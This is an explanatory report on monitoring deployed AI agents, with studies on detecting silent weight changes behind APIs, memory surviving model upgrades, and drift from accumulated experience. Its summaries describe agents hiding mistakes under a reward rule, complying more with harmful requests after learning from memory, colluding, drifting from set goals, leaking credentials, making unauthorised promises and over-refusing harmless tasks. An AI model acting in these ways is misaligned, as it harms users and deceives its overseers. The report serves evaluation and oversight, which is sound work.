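When the probabilities are hidden, the replies alone can reveal a change to the weights. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely first token of the reply. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time, even after a slight change to the weights. A border input produces sometimes one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other, until a slight change breaks the tie and only one still appears. The paper proves that, as temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change goes to infinity for border inputs (for almost any direction of change) and to zero for all other prompts.

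The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using up to five border inputs for each and collecting three new replies to each input per day. With only three replies, an unchanged model with two equally likely tokens will give the same token every time in a quarter of cases, so the researchers combined results across inputs and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

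A detected change can come from an infrastructure fault rather than new weights. The same paper describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. If such a fault affected one team's requests more than the other's, the two teams would get different service from the same model.

Both of these methods usually compare an endpoint with its own past. Comparing it with a trusted copy is the problem that *Model Equality Testing* (2024) set out: given samples from a reference distribution P and an API's distribution Q, decide whether P = Q. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with very simple questions, such as asking for a random letter, number or colour. Models have favourites, and the favourites differ. Each of five questions yields a p-value, pⱼ,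 and the test combines them. With equal weights, the formula is

p = 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan[ (1/5) Σⱼ tan(π(1/2 − pⱼ)) ]

If four questions give p-values of 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference, and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005, so one clear difference still shows in the combined result. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, the test detected most substitutions with 250 requests, which cost less than five US cents for each of the four models priced.

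Miao and colleagues also found that changing the configuration alone can make the test reject, even when the model is the same. For the insurer, this means sending the questions as bare requests from each team's account, without instructions or memory, and alternating between the accounts on the same days. If the bare requests match and the full agents differ, something the insurer added probably caused the difference. Testing an account against itself is also worthwhile. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study of ChatGPT in 2023 in which versions compared with themselves disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

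These tests don't prove that two sets of weights are identical. A test that finds no difference may have been too weak to detect one. A dishonest provider could also recognise published test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, a threat that *One Token Is Enough* (2026) lists. Using new, unpublished prompts helps guard against this. Stricter checks need more cooperation or access. Testers with a trusted copy of the model can fix the random seed and compare replies token by token, an approach that *DiFR* (2025) contrasts with tests on distributions. *FlashProve-Next* proposes that the provider prove that a committed set of weights produced each reply, without revealing the weights.

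### Weights that change with use

A model can change because people use it, as well as through the provider's decisions or mistakes. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory as already in wide use and weight changes after release as a subject of research. Their description of weight changes is already out of date for reinforcement learning on production traffic, which Cursor uses to train Composer.

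Automatic learning for individual customers is less advanced, and Cursor was still exploring it. A customer can pay for one-off fine-tuning on its own data, but then a person decides when the weights change and can record the date. The sleep-like phase that Behrouz and colleagues proposed remains a research method.

A provider may not advertise these details, so an operator should ask whether use trains the model, how often, and whether all customers receive the same updated model or each gets its own. The operator needs the answers to know whether testing the insurer's two teams on the same day is enough to ensure that both use the same weights.

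After an update, testers should repeat all their probes, including those that seem unrelated to it, because training for one trait can shift another. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "nerdy" conversational style. An update that made the insurer's agents more polite could conceivably make them less willing to admit a mistake.

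### Comparing agents across an update

The best reference point is the release *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved before any learning from use. Without it, nobody can tell how much of an agent's current behavior was present at release. An insurer that rents its model can't save the checkpoint and has to rely on the provider to keep the old version available. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends automatic gates that block a new version until it passes the operator's checks. If the provider lets customers choose when to switch, these gates give testers time to probe both versions. Otherwise, testers need to finish probing the old version before the provider withdraws it.

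The record of each result should include the model version that produced it, so that the analysis can treat version as a factor alongside team and memory. This works only if the teams overlap in the versions tested. If the insurer tests all its claims agents in May and all its audit agents in July, and the provider retrains the model in June, no statistical method can separate the effect of the retraining from the effect of the team. Testing some agents from each team on each version avoids this problem.

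The updated copy described earlier has the veteran's notes and retrained weights. To find out what the retraining did, testers can run the same memory on both versions, and then run both versions with no memory. Suppose the agents hide mistakes at these rates under the claims team's reward rule:

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran's notes | 30% | 18% |
| Empty memory | 15% | 13% |

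The update lowers the rate by 12 points for an agent with the notes and by 2 points for one without. The 10-point difference is an interaction between the update and the notes, which means the retraining mostly changed how the model responds to them. A provider that tested only the model without the notes would report a small improvement, while the insurer would see a large one. At another company with different notes, the same update might have no effect or raise the rate.

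Even this table doesn't show that the agent wrote its existing notes with the old weights and will write later ones with the new weights. An update can immediately change how an agent interprets its past, but it can only gradually change what the agent chooses to keep.

### Old memory, new model

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, September 2026) separates these two effects by treating the model that writes a memory and the model that reads it as different components. The researchers created 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions about facts, changes over time, contradictions and similar matters. The answers were random codes, so a model couldn't know them from its training, chance accuracy was effectively zero, and the researchers could mark responses exactly.

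Two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, each wrote memories of every history both as free-form notes with a size limit and as records in a fixed structure, such as project, deadline, date, where the model fills in only the values. Both models then read both sets of memories. For comparison, they also answered from the full transcript and from passages that a search system retrieved, since neither requires a model to write it.

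| Memory | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed records written by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed records written by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Full transcript | 71.2% | 91.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 53.5% | 56.5% |

Qwen's accuracy was 13.3 points lower with notes inherited from Llama than with its own, while Llama's was 9.9 points higher with notes inherited from Qwen. Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether changing the writer lowered a combined measure by more than five points. It did not, because Llama's gain nearly offset Qwen's serious loss, which an average alone would have hidden.

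The table suggests that the results depend more on which model wrote the notes than on a mismatch between the two models' styles. Both models scored about 47% with Qwen's notes and lower with Llama's. In preliminary tests, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, against 64.5% for Llama's. Having Qwen rewrite Llama's notes in its own style did not help. The researchers attributed about 80% of the accuracy lost with notes to the writing stage, which means that the facts were mostly missing before the new model read the notes.

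The fixed records hardly differed between writers. However, Goyal and Ray had designed the structure around the events in their histories, and the models used a different method to read these records than to read the notes. An agent's diary of difficult insurance cases would be harder to fit into a fixed structure.

They also upgraded the embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that a search can find similar ones. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old index, 47.5% with half the passages converted, and 54.5% after the whole index was rebuilt. The old and new lists had the same length, so the system kept running and reported no error. If the insurer's supplier had finished converting one team's store and only half of the other's, the teams would differ for a reason that could not be found in the notes or the weights. The inventory therefore has a separate row for retrieval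 settings.

Rewriting inherited notes without the original history did not bring a model to 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes in any of the 48 cases in either direction. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, while Llama reached it in none because it hit its output limit before finishing. An insurer that keeps its agents' full logs can also have the old and new versions write notes on the same three months, to measure changes in how they write notes separately from changes in how they read them. Those logs contain customers' private details, which is a good reason to restrict access and set a date for deleting them.

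The study covers two small models from different families, and switching between them is a bigger change than most updates. It also measures recall of facts, but an agent could inherit every fact in its predecessor's notes without the predecessor's habit of hiding mistakes, or inherit the habit without the facts.

Its record-keeping is worth copying whatever the memories contain. The researchers recorded the versions of the code, models and tokenizers (which split text into tokens), the random seeds and a checksum for each memory store. Their software would not start a run if the served model's name or context limit was wrong. Early on, they found and fixed a fault that reused stored answers across repeats meant to measure random variation. They also tested 20 of the 160 questions as a quick check after an upgrade. The resulting estimates were off by about 10 points on average, which is accurate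 enough to detect a collapse but too imprecise for the insurer, whose entire gap between teams is 20 points.

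## How much accumulated experience changes conduct

Now that its records are complete, the insurer can see that all twelve agents have changed since April. This could spoil the comparison, depending on whether they have changed in the same way.

*Drift* is an agent's movement away from its own starting behaviour. *Divergence* is the movement of agents away from one another. Take one fixed set of probes under one fixed reward rule, and write hᵢ(t) for the rate at which agent i hides its mistakes at time t. The drift of agent i is

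dᵢ = hᵢ(t) − hᵢ(0)

and the divergence between agents i and j is

hᵢ(t) − hⱼ(t) = dᵢ − dⱼ

The two sides are equal because identical copies start at the same rate. Any drift that both agents share cancels out.

Suppose the model hid 5% of its mistakes on release, and after three months all twelve agents hide 15% under the same rule. The comparison between teams is as sound as it was in April, but anyone who reports 15% as the released model's rate is reporting three times the true figure. Suppose instead that the model hid 20% of its mistakes on release, and that the rate then rises by 10 points for the claims agents and falls by 10 for the audit agents. Average drift is zero, but the teams now differ by 20 points because of their histories alone. Divergence within a team is less harmful, because it makes the team's average less certain but doesn't by itself bias the comparison towards either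 team.

(Shared drift cancels only while the rule stays fixed. Experience might also make agents more responsive to whatever rule they work under, and then the gap between teams would grow even if all twelve memories were the same. Incentives would still be the cause, but fresh copies would show a smaller gap.)

Most experiments on accumulated experience measure drift by testing a model with and without memory, or early and late in its work. To show divergence, researchers have to give one model at least two different histories and then run the same test after each.

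They also have to run real agents, which not every paper on the subject does. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a drop in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and a threefold rise in human interventions, but these figures come from 847 simulated workflows spanning 18 simulated months, which Rath modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude models. A reader could easily mistake the projections for field results because the paper's list of limitations refers to "observation windows" and to data from financial services. The projections follow from the simulation's assumptions, so the insurer can't use them to estimate how far its own agents have drifted.

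### Ordinary work and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents gain experience from harmless tasks only, and then gave them harmful ones. The agents did web tasks or household chores in a simulator, and the software summarized their work as reusable procedures. At each later step, an agent received the three most relevant procedures, while the model's weights stayed the same. The table shows the share of harmful requests that five of the seven models carried out before and after gaining this experience.

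| Model | Browser tasks (BrowserART) | Other web tasks (Agent-SafetyBench) | Household tasks (SafeAgentBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

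The effect varies a lot with the test. Across all seven models, scores rose by 6 to 14 points on the browser tasks but only 1.8 to 6.7 points on the other web tasks. A rise of 1.8 points could easily be chance. The fact that scores rose in all 21 comparisons is less likely to be chance, even though the comparisons aren't fully independent because the models faced the same tasks.

Longer prompts can change behaviour by themselves, so Zhao and colleagues also tested agents with the stored notes removed and the system instructions padded to the same length. In this version of the experiment, where agents kept learning as they worked, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks at the start, 51% with its notes and 38% with the padding. The increase therefore came from the content of the notes. The researchers think the notes make an agent readier to act and less ready to refuse because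 they are all about how to get a task done.

In 18% to 39% of the household cases that flipped from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, the stored examples had mainly helped the agent format its output properly. Those agents had looked safe beforehand because they couldn't complete the task. This counts as drift by the definition above, but it is a gain in competence more than a loss of restraint.

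*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bigger change in a coding agent. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising the strategies that worked. Access to those summaries lowered its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code from 99.4% to 54.4%, and raised the share it fulfilled from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the summaries, it neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference only, and to decide for itself, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

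Both experiments compare a model with a history to the same model without one, so both show drift. If all twelve of the insurer's agents became more willing to act because they had all spent three months completing tasks, the comparison between teams could still be valid.

Another part of the study by Zhao and colleagues does show agents with the same model diverging on the same tests, depending on their history. They mixed 50 harmful tasks into the harmless work and manually controlled what the agents remembered of them: only refusals, only completed tasks, or some of each. With GPT-4o on web tasks, agents that remembered completing harmful tasks became steadily more willing to do new ones. Agents with refusals in memory changed much less, but they also did worse on harmless tasks, apparently because they had begun to refuse those too.

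The researchers sorted the memories themselves, so the result doesn't show how far apart working agents would move on their own. But ordinary work could plausibly sort memories in a similar way, for example if a claims team's notes were mostly about closing files and an audit team's were mostly about rejecting them.

### Lessons from reward

The insurer worries more about agents learning that a certain kind of conduct is rewarded than about harmful requests. Shao and colleagues tested this with 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each listed past actions and the feedback they had received, and was followed by a new request. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply.

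Without memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With memory, they gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases on average, and reminding them that memories are only for reference lowered this to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the 71.8% is the rate for agents that already have such a history and does not show how often agents acquire one. The result also measures drift, since it compares memory with no memory.

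In a smaller test, a customer-service agent on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own history by dealing with simulated users for 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. The researchers found in the logs that, in the preceding ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and then come to associate refunds with good ratings. By contrast, when Shao and colleagues trained models on the models' own output, which changes the weights, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

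This result also shows only drift, in one simulated setting with few test queries, but it is a good reason to expect divergence. If a single customer can change an agent, two agents on the same team will start to behave differently as soon as one of them meets that customer and the other doesn't. Neither the model nor the team's incentives would explain the difference.

A lesson that was right where the agent learned it can also be wrong elsewhere. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) set up a maths environment in which an agent lost 0.7 units for using a coding tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool's extra penalty of 0.5 is therefore justified on an easy problem only if the tool raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/1.2, or about 42 percentage points. On a hard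 problem, the threshold is 10 points.

The agents worked through up to five rounds of easy problems, with their past choices and rewards in context, and then faced hard ones. Two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B had first been trained to use the tool, one with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, which rewards the better answers among several attempts.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
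|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

Easy tasks clearly made the Qwen agents use the tool less, but the effect on accuracy was less consistent. The untrained model nearly halved its tool use and lost only 4.5 points of accuracy, while GPT-4.1-mini did worst after two rounds and then partly recovered. The extra training gave the other two models a better start, but the advantage mostly disappeared, so a habit trained into a model may not last through months of use.

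Every agent again had the same kind of history, so the experiment shows drift. The same mechanism might make agents diverge if an insurer sent simple claims to one and complicated claims to another, but Han and colleagues did not compare agents with different workloads.

### Agents that learn from one another

Agents in a team may also learn from what their colleagues get away with. In a second experiment by Han and colleagues, eight agents on Qwen3-8B decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. In one version of the game, collusion succeeded if at least four agents joined in. Success multiplied a colluder's capital by 1.2 and failure multiplied it by 0.8, while an agent that stayed out kept what it had. If p is the chance of success, a colluder can expect a multiplier of

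1.2p + 0.8(1 − p)

which is better than 1 only when p is above one half. An agent's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do, and after each round all eight saw what everyone had done.

When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% of those trained with DPO and 35.7% of those trained with GRPO. The trained agents' rates then climbed. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. But when collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to almost nothing by the end, so experience improved the agents' conduct in those games.

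All eight agents read one shared history and changed together, so the group drifted with little divergence among its members. Separate groups could still diverge from each other. If only three agents had colluded in the first round of that run, the others would have seen them lose money. Two teams with the same model and the same incentives could plausibly settle into opposite habits because of a few early choices, and the insurer would be tempted to blame the incentives. This remains a guess, because Han and colleagues varied how hard it was to collude but did not test the effect of chance differences in the first round.

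Their third experiment shows that contact can also make agents more alike. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some instructed to push it up and the rest to push it down. An agent broke its role if it proposed a move in the wrong direction or no move at all. This was most common when one agent faced seven opponents. Breaches increased over the rounds for untrained Qwen3-4B and for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed low for Qwen3-4B with DPO training.

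So the training that wore off in the maths problems persisted in the bargaining. Where agents did give way to the other side, the difference they lost had come from their instructions. If the insurer's claims and audit agents regularly argue over the same files, those arguments may be why the two teams behave similarly, and the similarity would be poor evidence of a disposition in the model.

### Notes that agents keep rewriting

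An agent's memory can get worse even when no bad lessons go into it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model repeatedly condenses its experience into general lessons, in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They measured how well the agents did their tasks, not whether the agents behaved badly.

Their cleanest test used 19 puzzles from the ARC-AGI family, in which the solver must find the rule behind a transformation of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all 19 in one pass, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. But when it revised its lessons after each puzzle, its score fell to 52.6% by the tenth round.

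When a test starts from puzzles a model has already solved, its baseline is perfect by construction, and a few failures are likely on any repeat. The one-pass condition used the same 19 puzzles, which removes most of the doubt about whether this explains the result. A larger repeat gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of revising and 38.5% after ten. Results varied by about five points between runs, so the first drop could be chance, but the second is far too large to be.

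Zhang and colleagues then let four models manage their own memory, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete it, over 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 performed better with memory than without it, GLM 5.2 performed the same, and the other two performed worse. The drop from the best score was probably a little smaller than it looks, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

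Most of the harm came from rewriting old lessons. In a further test with GPT-5.4, accuracy at step 400 was 43.2% when the model edited them, 70.0% when it could only add new lessons without seeing the old ones, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records of what had happened.

The before-and-after scores show that an agent changes over time. The comparison of methods also shows that agents with the same model and the same experiences can come to differ from each other because they manage their memories differently. Two agents handling identical claims for three months could end up with different memories because one tidied its notes every night and the other once a quarter. Agents on the same team would then differ for a reason unrelated to the team's work.

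It is not yet clear whether rewriting changes honesty as well as accuracy. One fault that Zhang and colleagues identified is that a lesson loses the conditions under which it applied, and this could affect honesty. A claims agent might begin with a note to leave typing errors out of a report if they don't affect the payment. After a few revisions, only the instruction to leave out errors might remain.

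### Users' claims in memory

An agent's notes also depend on whom it has been talking to. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a sycophantic model, one that agrees with users more than it should, also writes down the user's claim. They first released the study in July 2026, and the figures here are from its October revision. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user makes a claim in one chat and a related question comes up in a new one. The first chat can affect the second only through a note the agent chose to save.

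Across sixteen models and two agent frameworks, the later answer relied on the claim in 68.1% of cases when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it hadn't. The 35.6% is roughly how often these models make the error without any memory of the claim, since nothing from the first chat had reached the second.

The gap of 32.5 points doesn't isolate the effect of saved notes, because the agents chose what to save and may have chosen the claims they were already most inclined to believe. But when Mao and colleagues strongly instructed agents not to save such claims, failures fell back to the level of the runs that had saved nothing. That instruction also covered the claims agents found persuasive, so the result is decent evidence that the notes themselves cause many of the failures. Editing a saved note helped less, cutting failures within the same subject from 36.3% to 30.3% in one framework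 and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other.

Newer generations of models failed less often, but a saved note still more than doubled their failure rate. In 38.8% of runs, the claim also appeared in the note with more authority than the user had given it, which will mislead both the agent and a tester who later reads the folder.

These results are more direct evidence about divergence than most, because they compare runs of the same models that kept a note with runs that didn't. But the tasks cover only one note and one later session, not months of work. If the insurer's claims agents hear all day from customers and the audit agents hear mainly from accountants, their memories will fill with different people's opinions, whatever either team rewards.

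### Long sessions

A long session can also affect an agent before anything is saved to memory. In 2025 Arike and colleagues put models in charge of a fund in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt set a goal, such as making the most profit, and messages during the session pushed them toward a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. Several models drifted from the goal in their instructions, seemingly mainly because they continued patterns already in their context.

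Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated this with newer models. At each step t they scored drift as

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 · (Gₜ − Oₜ) / Bₜ

where Gₜ is the money in stocks that serve the set goal, Oₜ the money in stocks that work against it, and Bₜ the whole budget. The score is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when all of it works against it.

GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, drifted as before. The newer models, which included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed practically no drift over 30 steps, in ten runs each, despite the long session and persistent lobbying. Citations of the 2025 study as evidence of how current agents behave should therefore include this result.

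The researchers then gave the newer models a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 steps and let them carry on for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, mostly continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

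This counts as divergence here because the same model, with the same goal and under the same pressure, behaved well after one history and badly after another. The inherited history was another model's work, which is realistic because an agent can take over a half-finished job or run on a new model with its predecessor's records.

The effect is smaller than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the score counts money the earlier agent had already invested, so a model could score badly for leaving those investments in place. In a related test, where the goal changed partway through, several models put all their new money into the right stocks but never sold the old ones. Second, in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put a queue of patients in order, nearly all the models recovered from the bad transcript, with Qwen3-235B the notable exception.

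A long session can also change an agent in ways that have little to do with misconduct. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models about themselves at various points in real coding sessions of thousands of turns, with questions such as which programming language they liked best. Answers were scored from 0 to 3, where 3 is the usual reserved manner of an assistant. In one session of 9,643 turns, they averaged 0.72 points lower than answers after filler text of the same length. Across several models, the gap was only 0.09 for basic identity questions, such as the model's name. The models had become chattier and readier to state preferences, and a single reminder restored their original manner. The drift is real, but it doesn't show that agents late in a session are more likely to hide mistakes.

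Another test by Menon and colleagues resembles moving a claims agent onto the audit team's rule. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions, without announcing the change in a new message. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude usually adopted the new one. If hiding mistakes works at all like choosing stocks, the same three months of claims work could leave the insurer's missing rate, h(claims, audit), near 30% on one model and near 10% on another.

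## Testing frozen copies with fixed probes

The insurer can measure that rate in its own claims agents by giving them probes with the audit rule attached and counting how often they hide their mistakes. A working agent may store the probes, so testers run them on a *frozen copy*, a saved agent state that they can test separately and then throw away.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the state of all twelve agents on the same day, preferably between sessions so that no half-finished conversation is part of it. The copy needs everything in the inventory, not just the memory store.
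2. Run each copy in read-only mode, so that nothing it does during a probe lasts. Its tools should act on dummy files, or it may close a real claim. An agent that usually takes notes may behave oddly if every attempt to save one produces an error, so it is safer to let it write to a disposable memory and restore the original before the next probe.
3. Give every copy the same probes, word for word, with the same tools and settings.
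4. Run a *no-memory baseline*: the same model and instructions, given the same probes with the memory removed.
5. Repeat each probe several times on the same copy, restoring it each time, to see how much its answers vary by chance.
6. Do all of this again with copies from other points in the agents' history, such as the end of each month.

The method has worked with fifty agents. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the agents at scheduled checkpoints without disturbing the simulation.

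An insurer that kept no monthly copies can try to rebuild them from its logs. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) describes how to create an empty, isolated memory store, feed in the past sessions in their original order, and only then give the probes. Because a model's output varies, the rebuilt notes are ones the agent could have written in April, but they may not match the ones it did write.

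If a probe includes a simulated customer or any other random element, that element should also be the same for every agent being compared. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) ran each task with the same five random seeds for agents with and without memory, so each run with memory could be compared with a run without memory in the same situation.

### The Enron mailbox

In the preprint *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) used most of these steps to test whether ordinary work makes agents less safe when nobody is attacking them.

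The researchers began with a test that doesn't work. They ran an email agent on 1,867 emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. One version of the agent remembered earlier mail and the other did not. Both versions accumulated violations over the months, such as leaking private information or making unauthorised promises.

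The version without memory had accumulated nothing, so the mail must have caused the rise in its violations. As Enron approached collapse, its staff sent more emails, on more sensitive subjects. Anyone who had followed only the version with memory would probably have blamed the memory for the whole rise. The insurer could make the same mistake if a flood in June led to a month of difficult claims.

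To remove the effect of the mail, Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested the agent on a fixed set of probes instead of scoring its daily work. They built its memory from the first ℓ interactions, gave it the probes in read-only mode, and repeated the test with a larger ℓ, so that only the memory differed between tests. Besides the Enron mail, they used two artificial streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. They gave the agent 40 probes at every 200 interactions.

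They count a violation as *memory-induced* when three conditions hold:

- a judge, which is another language model, labels the agent's answer with memory unsafe;
- the judge labels the answer to the same probe without memory safe;
- the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved from memory.

In one case, two employees had been promised severance pay in separate emails, one £15,000 and the other £25,000. An agent's memory had merged these into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

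Write U(x, ℓ) = 1 if all three conditions hold for probe x after ℓ interactions, and 0 otherwise. With n probes, the memory-induced violation rate is

q(ℓ) = (1/n) Σₓ U(x, ℓ)

The judge was too strict, so this rate is too high. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers and agreed with only 81 of the 161 cases that counted as memory-induced under the judge's labels. In one false alarm, the judge flagged the agent for leaking a patient's name from memory, but the name was in the email the agent was answering.

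The researchers argue that such errors raise the rate equally at every length of history and so can't create an upward trend. This isn't certain, because the judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe answers that agents gave with memory and 4.5% of those they gave without it. If retrieved material causes these errors, more of it may cause more of them. The main effect remains after the correction, at about half the size. Memory raised the share of unsafe answers in the 855 pairs by 20 percentage points according to the judge's labels and by 11 according to the human's.

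### Eight kinds of memory

The researchers repeated the test with eight memory architectures, which are different ways of storing experience and finding it again.

| Architecture | What it keeps | What it gives the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full Memory | Everything, word for word | All of it, in order |
| Short-Term Memory | A fixed number of recent items | The most recent items |
| Long-Term Memory | Everything, word for word | The items closest in meaning to the new message |
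| Generative Agents | Everything, plus the model's reflections on it | Items that score well on recency, importance and similarity |
| MemoryBank | Summaries of periods, in place of the originals | The most similar summaries |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Each item along with a summary of it | Similar items, often as summaries, after a model filters them |
| MemGPT | Several tiers, with repeated summaries of older material | Similar items from within the tiers |
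| MemTree | A tree whose upper entries summarise the lower ones | Entries along the best-matching branches |

On the artificial streams, the memory-induced rate rose to between 30% and 50% for MemTree, Self-Controlled Memory, Generative Agents and Long-Term Memory. For Short-Term Memory it stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, but the architectures ranked in the same order. Al-Tawaha and colleagues think that searching the whole history by meaning is risky because it retrieves material from unrelated cases, and that summaries add to the risk by blending cases.

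The researchers selected harmless messages on which at least one architecture had produced a violation in a trial run, so these rates don't estimate how often an office assistant misbehaves. They also tested messages picked at random and found the same upward trend at lower rates. If one email in fifty were as troublesome as the selected messages, an agent that failed on half of those and none of the others would commit a violation in 1% of its emails.

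The rise could have come from the amount of material in memory or from the order in which it arrived. To test this, the researchers shuffled the history, first in blocks of 50 interactions and then one interaction at a time, and rebuilt the memories. The upward trend mostly survived both shuffles, so they concluded that content matters more than order. MemTree was an exception, with a much lower rate after the full shuffle, probably because its tree depends on which items arrive together. A full shuffle can also put a correction before the error it corrects, so it may create some violations while removing others. With most of these architectures, then, two claims agents that handled the same cases in a different order would probably end up fairly similar.

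### Results at different lengths of history

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work on a user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. The tests covered seven combinations of four models and two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. In each of 20 probes, the memory contained a workflow note that the agent had written earlier and that could lead it to expose login credentials. The researchers varied only the amount of routine developer conversation around that note. They planted unique strings among the credentials so that a text search could detect leaks without a judge.

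| Routine material in memory | Lowest rate | Average rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 tokens | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| 10,000 tokens | 10% | 17% | 25% |
| 20,000 tokens | 10% | 20% | 35% |

Each probe changes the rate by five points. Between the last two lengths, the rate rose in three combinations, stayed level in two and fell by a single probe in two. The increase is therefore fairly convincing only up to 10,000 tokens.

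The researchers suggest that the extra material draws attention away from safety instructions, and that repeated mentions of configuration files make credentials seem ordinary. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. Adding 20,000 tokens about gardening instead would help, because this should do as much harm as the original material only if the first explanation is right.

A longer history doesn't always lower scores. *BioMem* (2026) tested memory systems on 100 medical questions while adding irrelevant conversations before the evidence. One system's score barely changed (74.0, 74.7 and 73.0) as the median history grew from 23,000 to 48,000 tokens. *MemTrapBench* (2026) uses stored history meant to mislead the model. In one scenario, scores fell from 92% with no memory to 36% with a quarter of the history, and then only to 31% with all of it. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) found that longer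 dialogues left recall of simple facts intact but badly damaged what it calls cognitive memory, which requires an agent to stay consistent with earlier conversation, not just repeat it.

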